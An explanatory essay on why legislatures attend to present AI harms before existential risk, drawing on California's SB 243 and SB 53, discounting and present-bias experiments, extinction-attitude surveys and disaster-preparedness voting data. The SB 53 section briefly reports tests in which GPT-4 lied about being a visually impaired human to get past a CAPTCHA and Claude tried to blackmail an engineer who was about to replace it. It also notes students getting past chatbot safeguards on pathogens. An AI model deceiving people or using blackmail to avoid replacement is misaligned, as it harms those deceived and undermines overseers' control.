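# Why near crises get attention before existential risks, and what this means for AI governance

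## What it means to put near crises first

Governments spend most of their limited time, staff and money on problems that are already hurting someone. They tend to put off dealing with dangers that have not yet caused harm, even those that could kill very large numbers of people. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this tendency in responses to floods, pandemics and climate change, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. In AI politics, the same disagreement is about how much effort should go to addressing the damage that AI systems do now, and how much to addressing the possibility that later systems escape human control.

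Two bills that came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2025 show the contrast. SB 243 dealt with companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the committee's analysis for a July hearing, described Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Legislators knew his name and could read his last messages. His mother sued the company behind the chatbot and, according to the Office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, testified for the bill at several hearings.

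In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up SB 53, a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One danger the bill covers is a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee relied on tests to illustrate this danger because it had no victim to describe. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to get past a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In another, researchers told Anthropic's Claude that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail him. The committee added that experts disagree considerably about how large the risk is, partly because there is still little evidence.

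Both bills became law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Neither law is specifically about extinction. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death or very large damage, short of extinction. State AI laws define it by numbers, and the threshold in SB 53 is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is so far below extinction that a legislature can take catastrophic risk seriously without having thought about existential risk. *Present harm* is damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as fraud, discrimination or harm to children.

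### Four properties of nearness

"Near" is a loose word for a danger. It covers at least four properties:

- **Soon:** the harm will arrive within the period that the people in charge plan for, such as a term of office.
- **Likely:** the harm will probably happen.
- **Precedented:** something of the same kind has happened before, so people have records and habits to go by.
- **Identifiable:** someone can point to the people who suffer, and not only to a share of a population.

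Some AI dangers have only some of the four properties, so they don't fit on a single scale of nearness. A single scale seems to work for the extremes, such as further harm to children from companion chatbots, which has all four properties, and loss of control over a future model, which many people would say has none.

Biological weapons are one possible near crisis. The Assembly committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to look into pandemic-capable pathogens, and got past the safeguards within an hour. If the danger is real, it is near, because anyone can already use these models. But the committee had no actual attack to cite.

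A present harm can also lack an identifiable victim. The committee described a secret experiment on Reddit in which researchers ran chatbots that posed as real people and tried to change users' minds on contentious topics. The manipulation took place, but it is very hard to say who was worse off for it or by how much, and someone whose opinion shifted a little is unlikely to testify at a hearing. Damage of this sort fits awkwardly under "present harm", and it may get less attention than its total size deserves because, like remote dangers, it has no identifiable victims.

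A danger can also seem likely without having a precedent. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, told the New York City Council that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI, as Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The danger he described has no precedent, and nobody could name its victims in advance.

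An example from outside AI suggests that people can fail to act on a danger even when it is both soon and identifiable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) retells the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, warned that cold could make the seals fail. The danger was one day away and threatened seven people whom NASA knew by name. But NASA had never lost a shuttle, and people inside the agency disagreed widely about the odds. Management aimed at a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later asked put it at about 1 in 100. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled their engineers. This is a single case, famous because it went wrong, so it cannot show how much each property matters in general. Price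 does give a reason to expect precedent to matter. Institutions develop routines for familiar risks, such as the checklists in cockpits and operating theaters, but they have had no chance to learn by trial and error how to handle a new one.

### "Near-term" and "long-term" in AI ethics

Researchers who study AI and society have long sorted their work, and each other, into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this pair of words mixes up four questions:

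- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now or effects much later?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work take in effects of every size or only the largest?

Each of these is a matter of degree. Other writers' definitions show the mix-up. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. That scheme has no clear place for the slow effects of present systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the examples of unfair algorithms in use today, which might entrench inequality for generations, and of applications that rely on large amounts of data and gradually change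 what people expect of privacy.

The confusion also leads people to argue about the wrong question. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem now.

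They find two kinds of disagreement behind such disputes. Some are about values. For example, a person who thinks helping the worst-off comes first will probably work on fairness whatever the forecasts say. Others are about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare. The same writers also suggest that much of the hostility between the camps comes from a real tension, since the most extreme outcomes are usually the least certain.

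Their argument rests on a handful of quoted definitions, not a survey of researchers. Both authors also place their own research in the area they call neglected, the later effects of fairly current systems. Neither fact weakens a conceptual point much, since such a point needs only a few clear cases. For the politics of AI, though, their list needs two changes. It should split "certainty" into likelihood and precedent, which Coxon's testimony separates, and it should add identifiable victims. The paper presumably omits victims because it is about how academics choose projects, but they matter a good deal in a legislature. When Padilla (2025) wrote to fellow legislators in support of SB 243, he argued from the deaths of two named teenagers.

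### How US states make law

Most American lawmaking on AI happens in state legislatures, which work under tight limits. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) counts ten full-time legislatures, including California's, 26 hybrids and 14 part-time ones. In 2015 the full-time legislatures had 1,250 staff on average and the part-time ones 160. Part-time legislatures may sit for only two to six months of the year, and four states' legislatures meet every other year, according to the American Dental Education Association's *State Legislatures Overview*. Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered ones (Squire 2017). A bill normally has to pass a committee and both chambers before it reaches the governor, and either a committee chair or the governor can stop it. In November 2026 an Ohio committee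 chair was holding eight AI bills that faced a mid-December deadline, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. In California in 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much broader forerunner of SB 53. States took up AI because Congress passed no comprehensive law on it, and Congress did not stop them from doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main federal attempts at preemption (overriding state law) in the following year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

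### Three separate claims

The claim that governments put near crises first can be a description, an explanation or a criticism, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The **descriptive claim** is that near problems in fact get attention first. Testing it requires choosing between two measures, concern and salience. *Concern* is how bad or likely a person says a danger is when asked. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the issues a person or legislature acts or votes on. A voter can have high concern about AI, telling a pollster that it might end humanity, but vote based on rents because AI has low salience for them.

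Votes on single bills are poor evidence of salience. The California Senate passed earlier texts of SB 243 by 28 to 5 and of SB 53 by 37 to 0, but the wider margin for SB 53 doesn't show that senators cared more about the remote danger, because none of them had to give up one bill to get the other. Lists of priorities are slightly better evidence. In December 2025, five associations of state and local officials defended state AI laws in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*. The purposes they listed were protecting children, workers, mental health and privacy, and preventing fraud and exploitation. Preventing catastrophe was not on the list, although SB 53 was already law. That fits the descriptive claim, but the associations were resisting a presidential order and had a strong reason to name the most popular purposes.

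The **causal claim** is about why near crises come first, which may be due to psychology or to the division of labor between governments. In November 2026 the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern the uses of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. At a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, similarly assigned child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A state that passes ten laws on chatbots and none on catastrophe may be following this division. But the federal government may not be working on catastrophic risks either.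 Fiefia did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and his Utah bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, which are among the main tools of SB 53.

According to the *distraction hypothesis*, attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to AI's present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, made this claim and compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. The hypothesis has to be tested by experiment. Its truth does not depend on how large the risk of extinction is, since a warning could be both correct and distracting.

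The **normative claim** is that putting near crises first is an error. *Nature*'s editors worried about the opposite error, and wanted less talk of doomsday and more of the risks AI poses today. Price answers with a rule of risk management that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the simplest version of this rule, an institution looks into every danger for which the probability *p* times the loss *L* exceeds some fixed amount *T*. This means looking into a danger whenever *p* > *T*/*L*, so if the loss grows a thousandfold, the threshold for *p* falls to a thousandth of what it was. Price uses commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude ceiling on acceptable risk for a technology that could cause human extinction.

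If Price is right, *Nature* was wrong to dismiss the subject, but it does not follow that existential risk comes first. Under his rule, a danger can deserve a serious look and still deserve less of this year's effort than chatbot safety, for instance if nobody knows what to do about it. Price himself wants a research community that works on both. The AI researcher Andrew Ng raised the practical doubt in 2015, in a remark that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote. He said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Ng's point was about what work can achieve now, and a person could accept it while agreeing with Price about the size of the loss. It was easier to hold in 2015, before researchers had models that lied to people and resorted to blackmail in tests.

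## Experiments on how people weigh distant and very large losses

People may attend to near crises first partly because a loss seems smaller to them the later it arrives. But timing is only one aspect of nearness. Psychologists and economists have also run experiments on deadlines, numbers of victims, rare events and human extinction, and some of what looks like indifference to the future has other causes.

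### Discounting and present bias

*Discounting* means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each year of delay. If a loss one year away counts δ (delta) times as much as the same loss today, a loss *t* years away counts δ^*t* times as much. With δ at 0.95, a $100 loss counts as $95 if it is a year away, about $60 if ten years away and about 60 cents if a century away.

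Someone who discounts like this may care very little about the next century, but the passing of time alone doesn't change their preferences. How they compare two future events depends only on the gap between the events, which stays the same as both come closer.

The beta-delta model adds one number, β (beta), which is less than 1 and multiplies everything that isn't happening right now:

- weight of a cost or benefit today: 1
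- weight of a cost or benefit *t* years from now: β × δ^*t*

*Present bias* is the extra weight people give to the immediate present. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.95, $100 counts as $100 today, $57 next year and $54 the year after, so nearly all of the drop comes in the first year.

Suppose a homeowner with these weights can fix a drain for $100. If she never does, a flood in year 6 will cost her $160. In year 0, she considers doing the repair in year 1. The payment weighs 0.6 × 0.95 × $100 = $57, and the flood weighs 0.6 × 0.95^6 × $160, or about $71, so she plans to pay for the repair.

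When year 1 comes, the payment is immediate and weighs the full $100, while the flood weighs only about $74, so she doesn't pay. But a repair in year 2 would weigh just $57, less than the flood, so she plans to do it then, and probably means it. The same thing happens each year after that. Even in year 5, her last chance, the flood weighs $91 against $100 for the repair, so she never fixes the drain.

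A homeowner with the same δ and no present bias would compare $100 with about $124 in year 1 and find the repair worth paying for. She might still put it off until year 5, because a later payment weighs slightly less, but she would pay then.

The flood in this example is equally large and certain throughout. Present bias concerns the property *soon*, but the timing of the prevention cost matters most. Present bias also does more damage when a safeguard has a long lead time, the time between deciding to build it and the day it works. If the flood would cost $180, it would count as about $103 in the homeowner's decision in year 5, and she would pay for the repair at the last minute. If the repair took three years to work, she would have to pay by year 3, when the flood would count as only $93, so she wouldn't pay.

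A field experiment on pensions by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi fits this pattern. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, employees were mostly unwilling to save more immediately but were receptive to saving more in the future. They could commit to increasing their contributions with every pay raise, which works because people make the commitment while the cost is still distant.

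Some psychologists would explain the attractive plan and the unattractive repair by how people picture distant events. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, socially more distant, or less likely. A homeowner thinks of next year's repair as "protecting the house", but of tomorrow's as a phone call to a contractor and a morning off work. The theory would cover three properties of nearness (soon, likely and identifiable). A theory that broad needs strong evidence, and its early experiments were small, so its standing depends on whether large replications across many laboratories find the same effects. Present bias doesn't depend on the theory, because the weights people give to present and future outcomes are enough to explain the homeowner's change of plan.

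### Lives saved now and lives saved later

People might discount human lives differently from a drain repair. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In one version of the question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programs to control pollution. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives 25 years from now. Interviewers then usually asked again with a different number for Program B, higher for people who had chosen A and lower for people who had chosen B. From the two answers, the researchers estimated how many future lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

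| Lives saved after | Number equal to one life saved today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

The last column shows that these people didn't discount exponentially. Under the researchers' formula, someone who discounted at a constant 16.8 percent a year would ask for about 20 million lives a century from now in exchange for one life today, but the median respondent asked for 45. The beta-delta model fits the figures fairly well with a β of about 0.5 and a steady discount of about 3 percent a year. The answers are consistent with present bias but don't demonstrate it, because nobody in these surveys made a plan and later broke it.

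Answers also varied widely around the median. Forty-seven percent of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people in 100 years, while roughly 10 percent chose the future program even when it saved fewer people. Parents with children under 18 at home discounted more steeply than other people at horizons of 25 years or longer, perhaps because they most want to protect their children while they are young.

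The survey question varied only how soon lives would be saved, but many of the answers were partly about how likely the benefit was, so the table is not a reliable measure of how little people care about future lives. In the Washington survey, the researchers asked respondents who always chose the present why they had done so. About 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which sounds like a real preference for the present. But 31 percent said that technological progress would provide ways to save people later, and 15 percent said that the future is uncertain. People who hold either of these factual beliefs may value a life in 2090 as much as one today but doubt that Program B is needed or will work.

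Shane Frederick's later work (2003) supports that reading. He put differently worded questions about present and future lives to 401 people and found that the apparent preference for the present could grow or vanish with the wording. Some formats brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others kept them out, and many formats revealed no preference for current generations at all. This is awkward for any government that relies on a single discount rate from a survey. It is also awkward for the assumption behind much long-range policy, which *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* describes, that the public gives much greater weight to its own welfare than to that of future generations. (Whether governments *should* discount future lives is a moral question, and no survey settles it.)

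### Urgent tasks and important tasks

A legislature may have good reasons to deal with an urgent bill before an important one. The urgent bill may be easier, its benefits may be more certain, and there may be time for the other bill afterward. Zhu et al. (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, ran five experiments to test whether people prefer urgent tasks even without such reasons.

In an experiment with 124 people, one group chose between writing a product review for three Hershey's Kisses and writing another for five, and almost everyone chose the five. The researchers told another group that the review for three Kisses had to be done within 10 minutes and the one for five within 24 hours. In this group, 31 percent chose the smaller reward, according to the Press Herald. The deadline couldn't have mattered in practice, because the task took only three minutes (Government Executive, 2018).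 In another experiment, some people similarly gave up a $25 gift card for a $20 one.

This effect also depends on something being soon, but here it is the deadline rather than the harm. The effect may therefore lead people to neglect slow dangers, which rarely come with a date by which someone must act. The effect is limited, though. More than two thirds of the chocolate group still picked the better reward, and the effect weakened when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs.

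*Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a master's thesis in psychology, provides evidence pointing the other way. Participants played a game in which they ordered a series of tasks, each with a deadline and a point value, to earn as many points as possible over several rounds. Those who planned the whole order in advance did nearly as well as possible. Those who chose tasks one at a time made the opposite mistake to the chocolate group, favoring valuable tasks and missing too many deadlines. The harder the game made it to serve both aims, the more they favored importance.

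The two results may be compatible. Wu's players could always see the point values and were trying to maximize their total, which probably works like the reminders that weakened the urgency effect. If so, people favor urgent tasks mainly when they can't see the stakes. A legislature's priorities would then depend on whether anyone keeps a list of what each bill is worth, as well as on deadlines. Dealing with an urgent bill first can also be sensible, since a bill that hasn't passed when a state legislature's session ends in mid-December may die.

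Medical Xpress (2018) describes three experiments in which people with a distant deadline for a task, such as planning for retirement, judged the task harder and committed more time and money to it. The effect was weaker for tasks with clear procedures. A distant deadline can therefore make people take a vague problem more seriously, at least when they have already agreed to work on it.

### Numbers of victims

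The size of a danger matters more for existential risk than for any other subject, though size isn't one of the four properties of nearness. *Scope insensitivity* means valuing the prevention of a harm about equally however many victims it has. If people are scope insensitive, a danger gets little extra attention for being thousands of times worse.

In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, 1993). One group considered 2,000 birds a year and gave an average answer of $80. The groups that considered 20,000 and 200,000 gave averages of $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the amount by a tenth.

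Critics objected that the survey also gave the deaths as shares of the bird population, and all three shares were small, from much less than 1 percent to about 2 percent. Someone who cares about the survival of the species could reasonably treat them as about the same. Respondents may also have been expressing general support for protecting birds rather than putting a price on each one. Neither explanation applies much to extinction, in which everyone dies, so the bird study is a weak guide to how people weigh it.

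Other researchers have studied how sympathy changes as the number of victims grows. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people $5 for completing a survey and let them donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about one girl in Mali, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, reported that sympathy and donations were both already lower for two children than for one.

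These experiments concern how people respond to identifiable victims, and their results would explain a lot about why a bereaved mother's testimony at a hearing moves legislators. But the results may be wrong or exaggerated. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with a larger sample of about 1,000 people and found no sign of the effect. It would therefore be unwise to use the original $1.24 difference to explain the politics of AI.

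*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the one direct test of messages about AI. It tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children mobilized them most. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. That may be right, but the test shows only how the themes ranked. Existential risk differs from job loss in size and in all four properties of nearness, so comparing themes can't show which of these differences matter. The researchers also work for organizations that campaign on AI, and the paper is partly an argument about how to campaign.

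Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more cleanly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median answer for extinction was lower, at 9.5 percent. Thinking about the city evidently made the difference in size clearer to them.

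But 9.5 percent is still very high by the risk management rule from the previous section, under which the probability threshold falls in proportion as the loss grows. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. So even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should, by this rule, put extinction first at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 percent. Most of these participants required a probability hundreds of times higher. They may reject the rule, as some people think a government's first duty is to those who are already suffering, whatever the expected number of deaths.

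### Rare events

People who have never seen something happen may treat it as less likely than it is. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared two ways of learning about a risk. They gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half saw two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles, and could click them as many times as they liked before making a real choice.

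One of the choices resembles buying insurance. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by clicking.

Much of the gap arises because the students typically drew only about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of drawing seven times from the second gamble without seeing the large loss is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. Nearly half of the students who sampled that little would therefore have had reason to think the gamble carried no loss, because they had drawn from it too few times to see one.

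This mechanism affects whether a risk seems *precedented* and, through that, whether it seems *likely*. It applies most clearly to officials who have run an agency for years without seeing the disaster it is supposed to prevent. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an official has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing one in a 20-year career.

The experiment's implications for existential risk are much less clear. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so everyone learns about it from descriptions, and people who read descriptions tend to give rare events too *much* weight. A voter who has just read a vivid account of an AI takeover might therefore overestimate its probability. But a legislator has probably read the same account and also spent years watching AI systems fail in ordinary ways without causing extinction. The students had only one kind of information,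 so their choices don't show which kind would have more influence on someone who had both.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Someone who has taken in both the probability and the number of deaths can still ask whether extinction is worse than the deaths alone suggest. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was greater, because only the last outcome also destroys the whole human future.

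*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people find human extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. The researchers used 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 and 100 percent dead. Those who chose the second were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

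In the British sample, only 23 percent did. The researchers gave other participants modified versions of the question and repeated the experiment in the United States.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
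| Humans die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, and the zebra and sterilization results suggest one reason. When nobody dies, or the dead aren't human, people pay less attention to the immediate victims and more to what the species loses. The American result for sterilization was weak, though, and could be due to chance. The effect of the reminder suggests a second reason, that many people don't think about the long term unless someone brings it up. The first reason concerns whether victims are *identifiable*, and the second whether the loss comes *soon*. A catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity already has billions of victims whom people can imagine, while the further loss from extinction falls mainly on people who will never exist.

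Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree more with Parfit if they thought harder. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the table is weaker evidence for that suggestion than it looks. Participants given the reminder were told explicitly that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people, while those given the plain version were told nothing about recovery. A participant who assumed that the survivors were doomed anyway had good reason to see little difference between the second and third outcomes. The version with a wonderful future gave participants a new and very favorable fact, rather than only drawing attention to something they had overlooked. It shows that people care about the quality of the future, but not what they would say about the future they actually expect. In a separate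 American sample of 183, people expected the future to be about as good as the present.

The researchers also put the plain version to people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, and 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. So the activists and the public differ a great deal even when probabilities aren't mentioned. Some disagreements about priorities that look like disputes over forecasts are probably about whether extinction is uniquely bad.

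Many people are nonetheless concerned about human extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that about two thirds of American participants and 70 percent of Chinese participants called extinction in the next 100 years bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The median American participant put its probability at 5 percent and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. The Americans thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing the risk, and believed it now spends 2 percent. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

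These are measures of concern, and they look quite different beside a measure closer to salience. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transportation and car crashes came lower. (Whether people also have a "finite pool of worry", so that fear of one danger lowers fear of another, is a different question.)

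The inconsistency also appears within a single sample. Of the 185 Americans, 63 percent wanted preventing extinction to be the top priority, but 71 percent estimated the probability of extinction as lower than the level they had said would justify putting it first. At least 34 percent of the sample must therefore have said that preventing extinction should come first and given numbers implying that it shouldn't.

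Coleman and colleagues tried twice to show people how to reason about extinction, and neither attempt led people to put it first. In the first, thinking about the city of one million lowered the probability that people required, as described above, but it didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and five ordinary issues. In the second, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most did well on the practice problems, but their priorities didn't change. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people without the training.

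So ignorance of the arithmetic is probably not why people give extinction a low priority. They may think that present suffering has a stronger claim, or doubt that the money would do any good. Two thirds agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century, but someone can believe that and still not know which program to fund. The measure of priorities is also unreliable. The untrained groups in the two experiments answered nearly the same question, two months apart, on a scale from −3 (the ordinary issue) to +3 (extinction). One group averaged +0.54 and the other −0.68. Since the average changed sign between two similar groups, most people in them probably didn't have a firm conviction on the question.

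### From individuals to legislatures

Participants in these experiments gave up a few chocolates or a few dollars, and in the studies of lives and extinction they gave up nothing. Legislators spend other people's money and answer to voters, donors and party leaders, so they can behave as the participants did for different reasons.

If the drain belonged to a county, an official with no present bias would pay $100 in year 1 to avert a loss she weighs at $124. But if she leaves office in year 4 and cares only about her own record, the flood in year 6 doesn't matter to her, while the $100 still comes out of her budget. So she puts off the repair, just as the homeowner did. Someone who saw only the drain couldn't tell whether psychology or the length of her term caused the delay. Committing in advance, as the employees did, is a remedy for present bias, but the official needs a reason to care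 about what happens in year 6.

Legislatures also have ways to correct individual mistakes. Staff can estimate costs, and a committee can plan a session in advance, as the successful players in Wu's game did. A full-time legislature can presumably do this better than a part-time one because it has a much larger staff. But hearings let people describe what has already happened to them, and a calendar full of deadlines may draw more attention to urgent business. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because the participants decided alone, outside any institution.

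A reversal like the homeowner's would be better evidence of present bias in a legislature. Lawmakers would set a date to pay for a safeguard, learn nothing new about the danger, and then postpone the payment when the date arrived. Even then, an election in between could explain the delay, since the lawmakers who set the date might no longer be in office when the payment was due.

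## How elected governments have prepared for past disasters

The county official put off repairing the drain because she would leave office before the flood. Elections could correct this if voters rewarded officials for making repairs. She would then have a reason to pay for one even if the flood came after she left office.

Many political scientists think voters don't reward elected governments for preparing for disasters. Suppose a governor is considering a $100 million levee to stop a flood that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year.

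1. **The cost comes now.** She has to raise a tax or cut another program before the next election, and the people who lose money will notice.
2. **Success is invisible.** If the river rises and the levee holds, residents see dry streets. They can't see the flooded town they would otherwise have had.
3. **The benefit may fall in a successor's term.** The chance of at least one flood in a four-year term is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. In the other 81 percent of cases, the levee holds back nothing while she is in office.

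A governor who skips the levee also has $100 million for other purposes, and if the flood comes, she can visit the victims and send them checks. Like the county official, she has reason to put off the work even without present bias.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this argument on the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For about 3,100 counties, they combined election results with federal spending records and a database of storm, flood, fire and earthquake damage. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself in other years, so that permanent features such as lying on a flood plain couldn't distort the result, and they also removed national swings.

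In their main estimate, disaster spending changes the vote share of the president's party, in percentage points, by

0.454 × ln(*R* + 1) − 0.136 × ln(*P* + 1)

where *R* is relief and *P* is preparedness spending, both in dollars per person over the three years before the election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gains the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 points. That works out at roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The preparedness figure is negative, but it is so close to zero that chance could easily account for it. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a reward for preparedness as large as the one for relief.

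Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By the 2004 election it spent only 5 cents, even counting grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help victims afterward, which pushed the agency toward relief.

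Healy and Malhotra also estimated what voters lose when governments forgo preparedness spending. A 1 percent rise in this spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Adding savings from later cycles raises the total to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual depreciation of the projects.

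The $15 figure that advocates of prevention often quote is rough. The standard error on the 0.105 estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and governments presumably built the most useful ones first, so the next dollar would probably save less. But even $3 saved per dollar spent would be a good return, and the government was spending very little.

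### Why preparedness earned nothing

To find out which part of the argument was responsible, Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which voters could hardly credit the wrong president. These projects earned no votes either. Healy and Malhotra take this as evidence against the explanation that the benefits arrive in a successor's term, but a project can be finished long before it delivers its benefits. A levee completed in the third year of a term may not face a serious flood for decades.

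They found a clearer difference between types of relief. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief that paid for shared services, such as clearing debris, won none that they could detect. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the results may show that voters reward direct payments, not that they dislike prevention.

One program suggests that voters can reward preparedness when they see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percentage points higher in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on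 the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program had helped limit.

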